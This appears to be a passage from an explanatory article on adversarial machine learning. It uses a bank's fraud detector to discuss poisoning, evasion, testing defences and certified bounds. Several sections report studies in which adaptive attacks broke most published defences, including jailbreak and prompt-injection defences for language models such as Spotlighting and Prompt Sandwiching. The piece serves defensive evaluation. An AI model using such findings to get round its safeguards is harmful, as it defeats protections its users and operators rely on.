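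The intrusion detector learned what normal network packets look like, and one setting determined how closely it fitted its training examples. A close fit performed slightly better than a looser one on clean data, but worse once planted packets made up about 1% of the training data. The looser fit's performance barely changed until planted packets exceeded 30%. With the close fit, the detector accepted packets very similar to any training example, including the planted ones.

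*SoK* (2016), a survey of attacks on machine learning, suggests that some tension between accuracy and resistance to attack may be unavoidable. The intrusion detector is an example, though its safer setting was only slightly less accurate. The safest spam filter was about as accurate as the others on unaltered mail, so some protection may not reduce accuracy.

#### Anticipating or reacting

The main reason to simulate attacks is to let the designer fix a weakness before anyone exploits it, or decide not to deploy the system. In their chapter, Biggio and colleagues recommend simulating an attacker who tries to get as far past the decision threshold as possible. An attack that only just gets through is a poor test because moving the threshold slightly would easily stop it.

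The chapter also mentions that, in some abstract models, a defender who only reacts to attacks, using a low-regret learner, can do about as well as one who plans ahead. Reacting is less attractive for the bank, because its reports arrive weeks late and a thief can do most of his damage before they arrive.

### Which quantities can the bank measure?

Both methods require numbers that describe the attacker, some of them guesses. The table lists the main risk factors for the fraud detector.

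| Risk factor | In the fraud detector | What the bank can measure | What it must assume |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who supplies data and labels | Account holders make the payments and decide which to report | How many reports turn out to be false when investigated | How many unreported payments were fraudulent |
| What share one party can supply | 25% is enough to stop the codes for gift cards | The share from accounts with the same address or phone | Which other accounts secretly belong together |
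| How long old data counts | 12 weeks, all weighted equally | Known from the design | How fast honest habits will change |
| What feedback leaks | Every payment reveals whether the bank wants a code | How many small test payments each account makes | Whether attackers share what they learn |
| Which features are cheap to change | The shop and the time of day are cheap to change, the age of the account is not | Fees, waiting times and the resale value of gift cards | How much an attacker is willing to spend |

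Because customers supply the labels, the bank is also exposed to a different kind of attacker, one who wants to harm a competitor. Suppose the detector also keeps a record for each shop, and a shop has 500 payments a week, of which 1% are fraudulent. If a rival arranges 11 extra purchases a week and falsely reports them all, the recorded share of fraud settles above 3% and every customer of that shop has to enter a code. By comparison, stopping the codes for gift cards took 334 planted payments a week. A false report changes the record much more than an unreported payment does, because genuine fraud is rare, so the bank would gain a lot by investigating reports before it trains on them.

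The share of payments that one party controls is the hardest quantity to establish. Accounts with the same address give a minimum, but a careful fraudster would use different addresses. Instead of relying on one guess, the bank can state its conclusion conditionally, for example that the codes for gift cards stay on unless somebody makes 25% of the payments. It can then ask its fraud investigators whether one party could plausibly make that share, and lower the threshold if they are unsure.

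### Can an experiment show that a learner is secure?

Kloft and Laskov argue that experiments cannot establish security, because security concerns what could happen and not only what happens on average. An experiment can prove that a learner is vulnerable by finding one successful attack, but it cannot rule out attacks that were not tried. If 10,000 randomly chosen attacks fail, the tester can be 95% confident that fewer than 0.03% of such attacks would succeed, but an attacker who isn't choosing at random may still find one that does.

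For example, in 2013 Laskov and Nedim Šrndić tested a detector of malicious PDF files with the most aggressive attack they could think of. The attack succeeded on only 0.025% of the files when the detector used a nonlinear classifier. They had no mathematical explanation, but suspected that such a classifier was too hard for an attacker to invert.

According to Biggio and Roli, the attack suited linear classifiers but was too simple for nonlinear ones. They and their colleagues designed another attack for nonlinear classifiers. It needed only the direction in which the classifier's score changed fastest. Šrndić and Laskov later used it to show that nonlinear PDF detectors were vulnerable after all.

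However, an experiment can establish the worst case if the tester can find the best possible attack. The spam filters in Biggio and colleagues' test scored each email by adding up word weights, so the best attack with 20 changes was to make the 20 that each lowered the score most. The filters' measured performance against that attack is therefore the worst case for those emails and a limit of 20 changes. Testers usually can't find the best attack on a neural network this way, so they can't be sure that the strongest attack they found is the strongest possible.

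Proofs have a related weakness, because a bound holds only for attackers and data that satisfy its assumptions. Kloft and Laskov doubt that any analysis could give meaningful results for every attack, so they analyse specific attacks on specific learners. Biggio and colleagues object that a full mathematical model of a real system and its attackers may be very hard to build, but they admit that their own results depend on the data they used.

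The bank could check its calculation by adding simulated payments to a copy of its training data. If the codes stopped at a planted share of 10% instead of the calculated 25%, the formula is missing something important about the detector.

### Defences that failed stronger tests

The PDF detector failed when researchers designed an attack for it, as have many other defences whose inventors reported good results. In 2018 Anish Athalye, Nicholas Carlini and David Wagner examined nine defences against altered pictures, all newly accepted by a leading conference. They broke six completely and one partly. The two that held up both used adversarial training.

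In 2020 Carlini, Florian Tramèr and two colleagues circumvented all 13 defences they examined, although each defence's inventors had tried to test it with adaptive attacks. The group chose these defences partly because they made good teaching examples.

*The Attacker Moves Second* (Nasr, Carlini and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 defences for large language models. Some were meant to prevent *jailbreaks*, in which a user gets a model to do something its maker has forbidden. Others were meant to prevent *prompt injection*, in which someone hides instructions in material the model reads, so that it acts against its user. The inventors of most of the defences had reported that almost no attacks succeeded, but adaptive attacks succeeded more than 90% of the time against most of the 12.

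Two of the defences, Spotlighting and Prompt Sandwiching, are meant to keep the model focused on the user's request. A fixed set of known attacks succeeded against them as little as 1% of the time, but an adaptive attack succeeded more than 95% of the time. In a competition, more than 500 participants found 265 successful attacks on Spotlighting and 178 on Prompt Sandwiching. Two adaptive attacks succeeded 96% and 98% of the time against a third defence, RPO, which adds protective wording to the model's instructions.

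Across the three studies, researchers broke at least 32 of 34 defences wholly or in part. This doesn't mean that 94% of all defences would fail, because the researchers chose which ones to attack, and Carlini, an expert at breaking defences, took part in all three studies. Seven of the nine defences in the 2018 sample failed, and that sample is probably the most representative because it came from a single conference.

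Nasr and colleagues allowed their attackers a large amount of computing power because they wanted to find out whether each defence could be broken, not how hard it was to break. They argue that a defence isn't secure if a cluster of processors can defeat it in a day. That is a reasonable standard for a general claim of robustness, but the bank also needs to know how much an attack would cost the attacker, because an attack that costs more than it earns may not be worth preventing.

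#### What a convincing test needs

Many of these evaluations went wrong because they only nominally tested the defence against attacks it had not been designed to face. The inventors reused known attacks, or ran general attack programs with little computing power. The choice of attack matters just as much when attacks target training data. Reject On Negative Impact caught every dictionary email but few focused ones, so a test with dictionary emails alone would have made it look perfect.

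Testers should also keep increasing the attack's strength, because a defence that works against small changes may fail against larger ones. Biggio and Roli report a test on a humanoid robot's vision system, which recognized 28 kinds of objects. The defence rejected pictures that looked too different from the training examples. It worked against small changes, though it caused some extra mistakes on unaltered pictures, but it failed against larger changes that still didn't make the object look like anything else to a person.

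Evaluators can check a test by letting the simulated attacker change the entire picture. The attacker can then replace it with one that the model assigns to any class he wants, so accuracy under attack should fall to zero. If it doesn't, the simulated attack is too weak, and the results for smaller changes are also unreliable.

Simple programs usually find better attacks on image classifiers than people do. For language models, however, Nasr and colleagues report that such programs are slow and unreliable, and that expert humans routinely outperform them. A failed automated attack is therefore weaker evidence of safety for a chatbot than for an image classifier, and a thorough test of a chatbot has to include people.

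### What certified defences prove

A *certified defence* comes with a proof that no attack within stated limits, however clever, can do more than a certain amount of harm.

Jacob Steinhardt, Pang Wei Koh and Percy Liang published a certificate against poisoning in 2017. It applies to a defender who removes outliers and then chooses the classifier with the lowest total loss on the remaining data. Let $L(\theta)$ be the average loss of a classifier $\theta$ on the clean examples, and suppose the attacker adds $r$ examples for every clean one. The argument has three steps:

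1. The loss of the trained classifier $\hat\theta$ on the clean examples is at most its loss on the clean and planted examples together, because losses are never negative.
2. Training minimizes that combined loss, so no other classifier $\theta$ has a lower one.
3. For any such $\theta$, a planted example adds at most the largest loss that an example can have and still survive the removal of outliers.

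If $F$ is the set of examples that survive, then for every $\theta$

$$L(\hat\theta)\le L(\theta)+r\max_{z\in F}\ell(z;\theta)$$

The right-hand side doesn't depend on what the attacker does. If the defender can find a classifier whose average clean loss is 0.05 and whose loss on any surviving example is at most 3, then after an attacker plants 3% extra data, the trained classifier's clean loss is at most $0.05+0.03\times3=0.14$. If the loss is at least 1 for each mistake, the trained classifier gets at most 14% of the clean training examples wrong.

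To extend this to new data, Steinhardt and colleagues assume that the data set is large enough for training and test errors to be similar, and that outliers in the clean data have little effect on the classifier. The rule for removing outliers must also be independent of the planted data, which it was not in the experiment with handwritten 1s and 7s. The second step requires training to find the true minimum, which nobody can guarantee for a neural network.

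The protection the certificate gives depends on the data. Steinhardt and colleagues found that a simple defence protected classifiers of handwritten digits and of pictures of dogs and fish. But for film reviews, adding 3% planted data raised the test error from 12% to 23%. Their method also produces an attack that often comes close to the upper bound, so a defender can compare the bound with the damage an actual attack does.

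#### Voting and noise

Alexander Levine and Soheil Feizi proposed a certificate that also works for neural networks. The defender splits the training data into groups by a fixed rule, trains a separate model on each group and lets the models vote. One planted example can affect only one group and therefore only one vote.

The bank could divide its accounts into 50 groups in this way. Each group would make about 240 night-time gift card payments in 12 weeks, of which about 10 would be fraudulent. By chance, about a quarter of the groups would record a fraud share below 3%, so roughly 37 of the 50 detectors would vote for a code. To force a tie, an attacker would have to change 12 of those votes, which requires accounts in at least 12 groups. Someone with 11 accounts can't do it, whatever he buys or reports. But the certificate gives no guarantee against a fraudster with hundreds of accounts,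 since he probably has some in every group.

The drawback is that each model learns from much less data. On CIFAR-10, which has 50,000 training pictures, Levine and Feizi could certify half of the test pictures against only nine planted ones. For the simpler task of recognizing handwritten digits, they could certify half against more than 500 planted pictures.

*Randomized smoothing*, which Jeremy Cohen, Elan Rosenfeld and Zico Kolter analysed in 2019, provides a certificate against evasion. The defender adds random noise to many copies of a picture and takes the most common answer. If noise with standard deviation $\sigma$ leaves the answer the same with probability $p$, above one half, then no change smaller than

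$$\sigma\,\Phi^{-1}(p)$$

can alter the result. The size of a change is the square root of the sum of its squared pixel changes, and $\Phi^{-1}(p)$ is the number of standard deviations below which a share $p$ of a bell curve lies. With $\sigma=0.25$ and $p=0.977$, the limit is 0.5.

On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the method certified correct answers for 49% of the test pictures against changes smaller than 0.5. A change of about that size, spread evenly over a typical picture, would alter each colour value by about a third of one step on the usual scale of 0 to 255. It could also shift a single colour value by half the scale if the rest of the picture stayed the same. The noise reduced accuracy on unaltered pictures. The defender also has to classify many thousands of noisy copies of a picture to certify one answer.

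These certificates provide the proof that Kloft and Laskov demand, but the defender still has to decide whether real attackers would stay within the limit.

### Official classifications and legal duties

In March 2025 the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) published *Adversarial Machine Learning* (NIST AI 100-2 E2025), a classification of attacks and defences. It sorts attacks by the kind of system, the stage of learning they affect, and the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. Most of this matches Biggio and colleagues' description of an attacker, and the report keeps the older distinctions between poisoning and evasion and between integrity and availability.

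The main additions concern systems that generate text or pictures. NIST includes prompt injection, attacks through components that a developer obtains from others, and misuse, where the attacker wants to get around a model's restrictions. The classification can help the bank check for kinds of attack it has overlooked. But it provides a shared vocabulary rather than a way to calculate risk, so the bank would still need its own analysis to find that a fraudster needs 25% of the payments.

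Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk AI systems to have an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity, including measures against poisoning and evasion where appropriate. The duties for high-risk systems apply from December 2, 2027 or August 2, 2028, depending on the system, according to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The Act counts credit scoring as high-risk but exempts systems that detect financial fraud, so Article 15 would probably not apply to the bank's detector.
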